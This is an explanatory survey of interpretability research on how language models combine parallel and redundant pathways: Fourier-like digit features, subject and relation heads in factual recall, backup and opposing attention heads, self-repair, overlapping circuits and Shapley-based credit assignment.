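### Waves and rules

A wave and a rule such as "ends in 5" can describe the same contribution to the logits. Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is exactly a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. A rule that adds 1 to numbers ending in 5 and nothing to the others can be written, with d = c − 5, as

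(1 + 2cos(2πd/10) + 2cos(4πd/10) + 2cos(6πd/10) + 2cos(8πd/10) + cos(πd)) / 10

In the worked example, three short waves together add 3 to the score of every number ending in 5 and at most 0.5 to the score of any other number, which is close to the effect of a last-digit rule. The total contribution alone therefore can't show whether a model uses several waves or ten separate last-digit rules.

Removing individual units could help distinguish rules from periodic waves. Removing a unit for "ends in 5" should mainly harm sums that end in 5, while removing a period-10 wave should weaken the correct answer to every sum. The heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B mostly behaved like rules, since removing the neurons for one rule usually did more damage to problems that fit the rule than to other problems.

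Some features are hard to describe with waves. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 has two sharp edges, which a few long waves can only blur. A neuron that responds when the two numbers are equal depends on their difference rather than their sum. Others respond to a few unrelated results, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature that favours "simple" numbers such as 360. Enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a limited range, but an irregular pattern may need nearly as many waves as there are numbers in the range, which is no simpler than listing the numbers.

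## Recalling facts: subject and relation pathways

To complete "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", a model must produce a word that is related to the Colosseum and names a country. "Rome" meets the first condition and "Spain" the second, but "Italy" meets both. Chughtai and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, handles the two conditions through partly separate contributions to the logits. Other models handle the last digit and the size of a sum in a similar way.

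The researchers wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations, such as the sport a person plays or the capital of a country. Each prompt names a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation (is in the country of). They kept only prompts for which the correct answer had one of the model's ten highest logits, and it usually ranked first.

Earlier research had found that MLPs in the early layers add many known facts about the subject to the vector at its last token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this vector can't depend on the relation, which comes later in these prompts. Chughtai and colleagues studied how the model then gets one answer from these facts at the end of the prompt.

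### Four sources of contributions

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of what it takes from each earlier position, so its contribution to a logit also splits by position:

contribution of a head = part from the subject + part from the relation + part from other tokens

The researchers averaged these parts over all prompts with the same relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject part was more than ten times the relation part, a relation head in the reverse case, and a mixed head otherwise. The fourth mechanism is the MLPs at the last token.

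| Mechanism | Reads | Raises the logits of | Share of the correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The subject's tokens | Things connected with the subject | 18% |
| Relation heads | The relation's tokens | Many answers of the right type | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | Both, usually with the correct answer near the top | 27% |
| MLPs | The residual stream at the last token | Many answers of the right type | 30% |

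The shares are averages over the whole dataset, measured relative to the average logit. They leave out several components that lowered the correct answer.

Subject heads respond to the subject almost regardless of the question. Some still raise the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Each head also specialises in certain kinds of fact. When the researchers applied the weights of one country head to the vector for "Michael Jordan", it favoured the tokens "Jordan" and "Nile".

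Relation heads and MLPs have the opposite weakness. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the MLPs together contributed most to "Niger" and "Burk", the start of Burkina Faso. "France" was not among the 50 tokens they contributed to most.

The model's final ranking includes both kinds of half-right answer. For the Colosseum, the three highest logits were for Italy, Albania and Rome.

### The Colosseum and Michael Jordan in numbers

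Two mixed heads, in layers 23 and 26, contribute to the Colosseum answer as follows.

| Head | Part | Italy | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.22 | From the subject | 0.960 | 0.722 |
| 23.22 | From the relation | 0.304 | 0.220 |
| 23.22 | Whole head | 1.257 | 0.938 |
| 26.8 | From the subject | 0.963 | 1.110 |
| 26.8 | From the relation | 0.109 | 0.095 |
| 26.8 | Whole head | 1.072 | 1.206 |
| Both heads | Total | 2.329 | 2.144 |

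The parts don't add up exactly, presumably because the heads also take a little from other tokens, such as "Fact".

Head 26.8 alone would produce "Rome". Head 23.22 favours "Italy" by a wider margin, so together they put "Italy" ahead by 0.185, which on its own would make it only 1.2 times as probable as "Rome". Components that favour countries in general should widen the gap, since Rome isn't a country.

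The same thing can happen inside a single head. On the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the part of head 22.15's output from the relation adds 1.082 to "games" and 1.026 to "basketball". The part from the subject adds 0.397 to "basketball" and less to "games", so the head's total is higher for "basketball" (1.427) than for "games" (1.354).

"Plays the sport of" may boost "basketball" so strongly because earlier heads have already copied information about Jordan onto those words. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by stopping most of the relation's tokens from attending to the subject. For the American football player Tom Brady, "football" then fell from first to tenth place in the relation part of head 22.15. But for Jordan, "basketball" rose from second to first, so this head seems to boost "basketball" whoever the player is. The position a contribution comes from therefore doesn't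 always show which words it depends on.

### Removing one mechanism at a time

Ordinary ablation can understate a component's importance in factual recall, because later components make up for the loss. Chughtai and colleagues therefore removed only each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits and left its effect on later components in place. They reported the change in the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Converted back into typical probabilities (geometric means), three of their results are:

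| Mechanism removed | Sport a person plays | Country a landmark is in | Main nutrient in a food |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 60% | 20% |
| Subject heads | 45% | 17% | 1% |
| Relation heads | 9% | 2% | 17% |
| Mixed heads | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| MLPs | 2% | 21% | 1% |

Relation heads hardly distinguish Italy from Spain, yet without them the model gives almost no country answers. These heads probably raise the scores of countries as a group above the rest of the vocabulary. Without them, a word such as "Rome" or "the" can score highest.

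Subject heads matter little for sports, probably because mixed heads also carry information about the player. Of the ten heads that contribute most to the sports answers, seven are mixed and two are subject heads. The researchers say that removing any of the mechanisms does significant harm. That seems too strong for the subject heads on sports and for the relation heads on the nutrient question.

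The researchers also acknowledge that the boundaries between the groups are somewhat arbitrary, that the dataset is small and that other mechanisms may exist. They found all three kinds of head in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and the larger Pythia-6.9b. But in Pythia-6.9b, one relation head produced "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head favoured the same sports for everyone. The division between subject and relation pathways may therefore be less clear in larger models.

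### The Jordan prompt in features

The attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues built for the same Michael Jordan prompt in their 18-layer model divides the work in much the same way:

- Features for "plays" and "sport" activate "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports.
- Features for Michael Jordan activate features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

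Some features for the name and the question also have direct arrows to "basketball", and these arrows resemble the contributions of Pythia's subject and relation heads. The Jordan path has a negative effect on "football", unlike pathways in the simplest additive picture, which only add support for answers.

The two pathways are complementary and largely separate, since inhibiting either one hurt the answer but had comparatively little effect on the other. However, the attention patterns were held fixed, so the experiment could not detect whether suppressing "sport" changes how strongly a head attends to "Jordan". Such a link is possible, because Chughtai and colleagues found a subject head in Pythia that attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city, although they saw only a handful of cases like this.

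The "Michael Jordan" group also includes features that are not specific to him, such as features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a similar pair of pathways for Jordan's sport in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also reports several pathways on almost every prompt investigated. However, its graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples were chosen from those successes.

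### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. One goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The other is a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help activate "say Austin" features. On the direct route, features for Dallas activate features for Austin without going through Texas. The word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which also support "say Austin". This last path acts as a relation pathway because it sets the type of answer.

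The researchers inhibited these groups one at a time. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. With the "say a capital" features inhibited, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

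They then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They built a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and took the California features from it. On the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the rest of the computation.

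The swap is good evidence for the two-step route, because a model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have answered "Sacramento". It is less informative about the direct route. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the direct route presumably still supported "Austin" but was outweighed. Because the researchers used inhibition, the result doesn't show how much each route normally contributes. Setting the Texas features to a neutral value, without adding another state's features, would better show how much the direct route supports "Austin".

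A later study, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), also compared the Dallas and Oakland prompts. When the city changed, 64% of the early-layer features carried over, and the "say X" features were in later layers. This suggests that prompts about different cities share some early processing and differ more in the last steps.

### The coherent feedforward loop

The two routes from Dallas to Austin form what the biologist Uri Alon calls a coherent feedforward loop, a pattern that is common in biological systems. One unit influences another both directly and through an intermediate unit, and both routes push in the same direction. If the effects simply add and multiply, then

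effect of Dallas on Austin = d + p × q

where d is the direct effect, p is the effect of Dallas on Texas, and q is the effect of Texas on Austin. The loop is coherent if d and p × q have the same sign. Suppose, for example, that d is 1, p is 2 and q is 1.5. The total effect is then 4. Blocking the Texas step reduces it to 1, while removing Dallas takes away all of it.

The routes are therefore partly redundant once the model has read "Dallas", but they aren't independent evidence, because both would pass on any mistake in identifying the city.

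*Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, a LessWrong post, reports that feedforward loops were more frequent than expected in all 99 attribution graphs it examined. On average, their number was 25.7 standard deviations above that in randomised graphs whose nodes had similar numbers of arrows. The count includes every triangle of the right shape, coherent or not, because it ignores whether each arrow is positive or negative.

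The method may account for part of this result. A cross-layer transcoder makes arrows that skip layers more prominent, so a shortcut in the graph might be a series of small steps in the original model.

### Several sequences of layers for one fact

The subject heads in Pythia read facts that earlier layers have added to the subject's vector. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined how that vector comes to hold a particular fact. They looked for an attribute-computation path, a sequence of layers that can process the subject well enough for the model to answer correctly. They called a path minimal if removing any of its layers makes the model lose the correct answer.

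They used 2,000 prompts for each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". For comparison, they ran the same prompt with Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Their method has four steps:

1. Copy Merkel's vector from one layer into all later layers, so that no further processing can change it. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" sets the end point for the search.
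2. Choose a few layers up to that point and pass Merkel's vector through only those. Give the layers in between the corresponding vectors from the Bill Gates prompt. If the answer remains "German", the skipped layers weren't needed.
3. Build the path by making the longest possible jump each time. In the researchers' illustration, jumping straight to layer 5 gives "English", but jumping to layer 4 works, and the next jump goes to layer 8.
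4. Repeat the search without the end point from step 1, so that the path can use deeper layers.

The first search gives the primary path, and the second may give an alternative. The researchers also tried joining the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative.

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average end of the primary path | Layer 4.6 | Layer 8.0 |
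| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average end of the alternative path | Layer 13.9 | Layer 18.1 |
| Prompts with at least one working hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

Most facts therefore have at least two sequences of layers that can produce the right answer, and about a third also have hybrids. The alternative paths are longer on average. In Llama they average 9.5 steps, compared with 5.9 for the primary paths, counting the embedding. Two paths count as different if they aren't identical, so they can share layers.

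Hochman and colleagues call their estimate of redundancy a lower bound for two reasons. Their search always takes the longest jump that works, rather than trying every combination of layers, so it can miss valid paths. They also searched with only two end points, the one from step 1 and the model's last layer. Trying the layers in between could reveal more paths.

These paths aren't quite self-contained. In about half of Llama's primary paths, at least one layer also had to pass information from the subject to later words. When the later layers received only the vector from the end of the path, and everything before it was replaced, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts. This fits the evidence from Pythia that words such as "plays the sport of" can pick up information about the subject before the final token attends to them.

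### Available paths and paths in use

The experiments on Llama and Qwen show that alternative paths are available, but not that the models use them all at once. Hochman and colleagues found the alternatives by feeding information about Bill Gates into the layers between the chosen ones. In a normal run, Merkel's vector is usually good enough to produce the answer "German" after the first few layers, so deeper layers may add nothing for this fact. The researchers leave open whether the model normally uses the deeper layers this way or whether these abilities are left over from training. The alternative paths could resemble backup attention heads.

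The layer where an alternative path ends also depends on the experiment. When the researchers replaced the Bill Gates vectors with a copy of Merkel's vector from the most recent layer on the path, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, with about the same number of steps. The researchers suspect the conflicting information from the Gates prompt had forced the model to work out the answer earlier.

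The results from Pythia are better evidence that several mechanisms act at the same time, because Chughtai and colleagues measured the contributions in ordinary runs. But they measured these contributions at the last token, after the model has loaded facts about the subject, so several heads could be reading a fact that the model had computed in only one way.

The first step of Hochman and colleagues' method could help settle the question. It stops all further processing of "Angela Merkel" after an early layer, but they recorded only whether the model still answered "German". If the probability of "German" fell, the later layers might normally be adding support for it. The fall could also come from giving those layers a vector unlike those they normally receive, so a fair comparison would need facts for which the search found no alternative path.

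## Completing a name: duplicate, backup and opposing attention heads

The alternative paths to facts in Llama and Qwen appeared only when researchers interfered with the models. Attention heads behave similarly in a simpler task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

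*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced GPT-2's name completion to a circuit of 26 attention heads. They scored the model by taking the logit of the right name ("Mary") and subtracting the logit of the wrong one ("John"). The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. Five of the eight heads in GPT-2's acronym circuit are among these 26.

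### Heads that copy the name

The circuit works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has already appeared.
2. Four heads carry this information to the last token, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

To find the heads in the last step, Wang and colleagues replaced only what each head sends directly to the output, using the head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names. Doing this to the three name movers lowered the score considerably, but doing it to two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised it. These two heads, called negative name movers, also attend to "Mary", but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, so they are an opposing pathway.

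The information about the repeated name reaches the name movers as two signals, one for the name itself and one for its position. Wang and colleagues altered each signal separately and measured the logit difference:

| Name signal | Correct position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to a simple sum:

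logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when the name is random. The two signals are partly redundant, since a correct position signal is enough for the right answer even when the name signal is random or reversed. Both signals change where the name movers attend rather than what they copy, but their effects on the output are nearly additive.

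The circuit also suggests that the model will make more mistakes when both names appear twice, as they do if a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes before the final one. With such a sentence, the model favoured the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

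Other heads had made up for the loss by supporting "Mary" more or opposing it less. The researchers selected the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four of them resemble the name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to "John". The negative name movers also opposed "Mary" less than before, and head 10.7 began to support it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, question whether backup heads exist to take over when name movers are removed, as the term "backup" suggests. They report that these heads also copy names in other texts, with nothing removed. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names on this task too. The name movers may, after copying the name, remove the cue that would make later heads copy it.

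### Measuring self-repair

Self-repair means that later components make up for the removal of an earlier one within the same run. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record how much each attention layer and MLP contributes to the logit of the most likely token.
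2. Replace the output of one layer with its output on a different prompt. Repeat this with 15 prompts and average the results, because single replacements are noisy.
3. Record the contributions again. Earlier layers can't react, so any change in later layers is a response to the removal.

In one example, removing the attention heads in layer 18 increased the contribution from the heads in layer 20. Most other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the likely answer, lowered it less. Across all the prompts, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit when the removed attention layer was near the middle of the model. For attention layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs.

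Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, although it could still contribute to self-repair in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers, and tested several families of models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

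self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's own contribution

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers found self-repair in many late heads, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit even rose after they removed a head that had supported it. The 70% figure for the Chinchilla model is an average for one kind of prompt and a whole layer of heads, so it can't be used to correct the result of a single ablation.

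### Repair without a replacement

Some of this compensation comes from normalisation, the division by σ before the model calculates its logits. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it usually makes σ smaller. Dividing by a smaller number increases all the remaining contributions. If σ′ is the new value, and no other component reacts, then

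change in the logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, measured relative to the average logit, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. Removing a head that contributes 0.5 then changes the logit by only 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of an ablated head's contribution on average. Elsewhere in their paper, they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. Researchers can prevent normalisation from compensating in this way by holding σ fixed during the ablation.

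When a later component stops counteracting a removed head, the effect can also look like repair. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.4. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2. By the definition above, self-repair is 1.4, although no component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

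A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. The researchers removed one late head from Llama-7B, whose final MLP has 11,008 neurons. In more than 40% of the cases where the head contributed strongly, a single neuron in that MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution. The neurons involved vary with the text, and many others make small changes that partly cancel out, so a short list of the most responsive neurons doesn't fully describe the compensation.

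Only some self-repair is therefore evidence of redundant pathways. The increased contribution from layer 20 in the Chinchilla model looks like a replacement, but normalisation and anti-erasure can produce the same total without a replacement.

### Why a model opposes its own answer

Wang and colleagues speculate that negative name movers help the model hedge, which would reduce the training loss from confident mistakes. Giving the correct token a probability of 1% instead of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss.

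Hedging doesn't seem to help on this task. A logit difference of 3.56 gives the right name about 97% of the probability split between the two names, yet the model ranks the right name higher 99.3% of the time, so it is already slightly underconfident. Hedging could still help in ordinary text, where repeating an earlier name is often wrong.

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described a more specific explanation called copy suppression, in which a head lowers a word's logit if the word has already appeared in the text and earlier components favour it. Removing the name movers should then weaken the negative heads' effect, because the earlier components favour "Mary" less. Wang and colleagues observed this weakening, and Rushing and Nanda cite copy suppression as a partial explanation of backup behaviour.

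The two explanations are compatible. Copy suppression describes what triggers the opposition, and hedging may be why training produces it. But copy suppression can't explain the opposition from late MLPs in the Chinchilla model, because the answers don't appear in the factual prompts. Those MLPs may control confidence more generally, but McGrath and colleagues did not establish why they lower the likely answer's score.

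### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Opposition is also common in newer models when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream in seven families of open models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

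In five families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If both outputs are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added. Layers further apart didn't systematically oppose each other. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion, as anti-erasure requires.

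The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer filters out the unsuitable ones.

This pattern can't explain the negative name movers, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families that lack it. The pattern is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and it concerns everything a layer writes, not just the layer's effect on the likely answer. But it means that in many newer models, a contribution measured at one layer may be partly gone after the next.

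### Twenty circuits for one task

Backup heads show that a circuit can perform a task without including every component that could help. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart for some sets of heads. The full model therefore still had important routes that the circuit lacked.

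In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues searched for such alternatives directly. Their two perfect but nearly separate circuits came from a search with an overlap penalty. The search gives each connection an adjustable score, s, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It looks for a small circuit that does the task and whose removal stops the rest of the model from doing it. For each new circuit, it also adds a penalty proportional to

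overlap = (sum of sigmoid(s) over connections in the earlier circuit) / (number of connections in the model)

The sigmoid function converts a score into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that the search keeps the connection. The search therefore penalizes reusing an old connection more than choosing a new one.

The researchers tested each circuit by zero-ablation, which sets every connection outside the circuit to zero. Even the token embeddings could then affect the output only through connections in the circuit.

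Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap between the first two circuits as close to chance. The model has about 32,500 connections, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, whereas these circuits share 96. They then ran the search 20 times, with and without the penalty:

| Result | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
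| Average connections in a circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Connections in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Connections in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |

The last two rows suggest that the circuits do converge on a common core, although the paper concludes that they don't. Twenty random sets of 929 connections would cover about 14,300 different connections, and almost certainly none would appear in every set. The actual circuits draw on a much smaller pool, and despite the penalty, they all include the same 11 connections, which achieve over 90% accuracy on their own.

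How different the circuits look also depends on what replaces the values on removed connections and on how much of the model's output the circuits must reproduce. With an older search method, the connections common to all runs made up 29% of those used in any run when the replacement values came from another prompt, but 4% when they were zeros. With another method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to choose between the two names, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Some of the variety therefore comes from requiring the circuits to reproduce only a small part of what the model does.

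### A circuit with three connections

Chen and colleagues started from the 11 shared connections and found a circuit with only three. The token embeddings feed the first MLP, the MLP determines what head 10.7 copies, and the head writes to the output. This circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time.

Its only attention head is 10.7, one of the negative name movers. In the intact model, this head attends to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers its logit.

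The wiring may explain how the same head produces the right answer here. The circuit omits the connections that determine where the head attends, so the head attends equally to every token so far. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the logits of the words it attends to should lower "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" ahead. The accuracy measure compares only the two names, so the circuit would count as correct even if it ranked many other words above both. This explanation is an inference from the wiring and the head's usual behaviour, but researchers could test it by measuring the circuit's effect on each name.

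Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three connections is indispensable. Removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowers it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The further drop is strange because the connections form a chain, so cutting one already stops whatever passes along it. The damage from a second cut must involve other routes, such as head 10.7's output to later layers.

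When the researchers prohibited all three connections, the search no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It did find good circuits when they searched separately on sentences that begin "Mary and John" and sentences that begin "John and Mary", with "John" repeated later in both. But the right name is always in the same position within each group, so a circuit could succeed by always choosing the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name is repeated. These results therefore don't show that the model can do the full task without the three connections.

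### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why circuits with little overlap exist. It assumes that the effects of connections on the logits are approximately additive, and that the correct token's logit exceeds every other token's by at least a margin γ. If removing connections changes each logit by less than γ/2, the correct token stays first, because its lead shrinks by less than γ.

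The rest of the argument relies on counting. We can divide the possible effects on the logits into small cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must share a cell and so have nearly the same effect. If a cell contains enough circuits, two of them must also have few connections in common.

This shows that two circuits resemble each other, but the theorem separately assumes that they resemble the full model. The assumption that effects add is also doubtful when a circuit leaves out about 97% of the connections, because such approximations are most reliable for small changes.

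The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof uses a simplified model in which researchers can remove only whole heads and MLPs. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, which gives at most about 2¹⁵² circuits of any one size. Tracking two logits on 100 prompts produces 200 values. Splitting the range of each value into just two parts would create 2²⁰⁰ cells, far more than the number of circuits. The theorem describes conditions under which different circuits could do the same task, so the claim that they do so in GPT-2 depends on the experiments.

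### Routes in use and routes carved out

Chen and colleagues argue that all the circuits are active in normal operation, and that each is one of many valid ways to do the task. In their view, circuit discovery still finds mechanisms that matter, but researchers should stop treating any one of them as the only mechanism.

The experiments support the weaker part of this claim, that GPT-2's weights contain many sets of connections that can choose the right name. Finding one set therefore doesn't rule out others. The experiments don't establish that the model uses each set as a separate route. Every connection carries some signal in a normal run, but that signal may not help to choose "Mary". An optimiser that can switch off about 97% of the connections may produce a route that never operates on its own in the intact model.

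The three-connection circuit looks like a route of this kind, since it gets the right answer from a head that normally opposes that answer. The larger circuits may be different. Recording their components during an ordinary run, with nothing removed, could show whether they favour "Mary" over "John" there too.

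## Measuring how much each pathway contributed

Cutting any one of the three connections in GPT-2's smallest name circuit barely affected the full model, while cutting any two damaged it badly. Removing one pathway at a time can mislead in the same way about how much each contributes, even with only two pathways and two tokens.

### Two pathways and one rival

Suppose the right answer competes with a single rival, and two pathways each add 5 to the answer's logit.

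| Pathways at work | Lead over the rival | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 99.995% |
| Either one alone | 5 | 99.3% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% |

Removing either pathway lowers the answer's probability by less than 0.7 percentage points, so the two removals account for only 1.3 of the 50 points that the pathways add together. In logits, each pathway adds 5, removing it subtracts 5, and the two contributions sum to 10. The discrepancy in probability comes from softmax, because a lead of 5 logits already leaves the rival with almost no probability, and a larger lead can barely raise the answer's.

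An effect is overdetermined if it has several causes that would each be sufficient alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that overdetermination is very common in neural networks, where many neurons in a layer do similar things, so tests on individual components systematically miss redundant causes. Backup heads are instead an example of preemption, in which one cause acts and keeps another from acting.

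Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity a somewhat restrictive test of their attribution graphs, because a mechanism can matter without being strictly necessary, especially when several work in parallel. That seems right, but it makes a graph harder to refute. If removing a pathway changes nothing, the pathway may be redundant or it may never have mattered. Removing it together with the pathway suspected of duplicating it can distinguish between these explanations.

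### Dividing the credit

Now suppose the answer gets its lead of 10 from a late unit that needs input from both pathways. Removing either pathway eliminates the whole lead, so the credits sum to 20, twice the actual effect.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, always sum to the right total. They add the pathways one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that each one makes. For two pathways, A and B,

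credit(A) = ½ × [effect(A) − effect(neither)] + ½ × [effect(A and B) − effect(B)]

In the example with one rival, the first pathway added raises the probability by 49.3 points and the second raises it by 0.7. Each pathway comes first in half of the orders, so each averages about 25 points. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses the same method inside a single attention head to divide the head's importance among the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies.

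Shapley values have a drawback for anyone who wants to know how pathways work together:

| How the pathways combine | Lead from A alone | Lead from B alone | Lead from both | Lost by removing A | Shapley credit for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Either is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The credit is 5 in every row, although the three mechanisms are very different. Giving B half the credit in the last row is also odd if B is a backup that stayed idle in the normal run. Direct logit attribution would give A 10 and B nothing, which better describes what happened on that prompt. Shapley values describe what the pathways can do across all combinations, including ones that never occur in normal use.

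They are also expensive. Three pathways have 8 combinations, but the 26 heads in GPT-2's name circuit have about 67 million.

A simpler number distinguishes the three rows:

excess = loss from removing both − sum of the losses from removing each

The excess is 0 if the pathways add, −10 if both are needed, and +10 if either is enough. It also depends on the measure. In the example with one rival, the excess is 0 in logits but nearly +49 percentage points in probability, so two pathways that add in logits can look redundant in probability.

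### Joint removals in GPT-2

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a large positive excess in GPT-2's name completion. On their prompts, the right name normally led by 2.57. Removing the three name mover heads changed that lead by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head individually.

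Gong and colleagues also show why measurements on the intact model can miss such heads. An idle backup head and an irrelevant head can have the same activity, the same gradient and no effect when removed, so no score built from these measurements can tell them apart. The researchers therefore measure each head's effect with and without the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed.

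This growth combines the head's interactions with every subset of the name movers, but measuring it doesn't require a separate experiment for each subset. If we pick one backup head and one other head at random, the method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model and 60% for ordinary single ablation.

The result depends on which heads the researchers removed. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to about 40%. This is good evidence that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. But the method can't discover redundancy unless researchers have already identified the main pathway.

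In their study of logic gates, Chen and colleagues removed one or two of the connections into a component and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They used the same task for both and repeated the test 30 times per component. For AND gates, as expected, removing two connections changed the probabilities about as much as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two changed them considerably more.

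Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, but the classification method nearly guaranteed this result, because it labels a connection OR only if the search that removes connections discards it. ADDER gates contributed more to the output than the other two kinds, but one search method found roughly equal numbers of all three kinds, while another found mostly ADDER connections.

An AND result, where removing either of two components stops the effect, doesn't necessarily mean that the two run in parallel. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that the same pattern appears when a later attention head depends on an earlier one, since the effect needs both heads.

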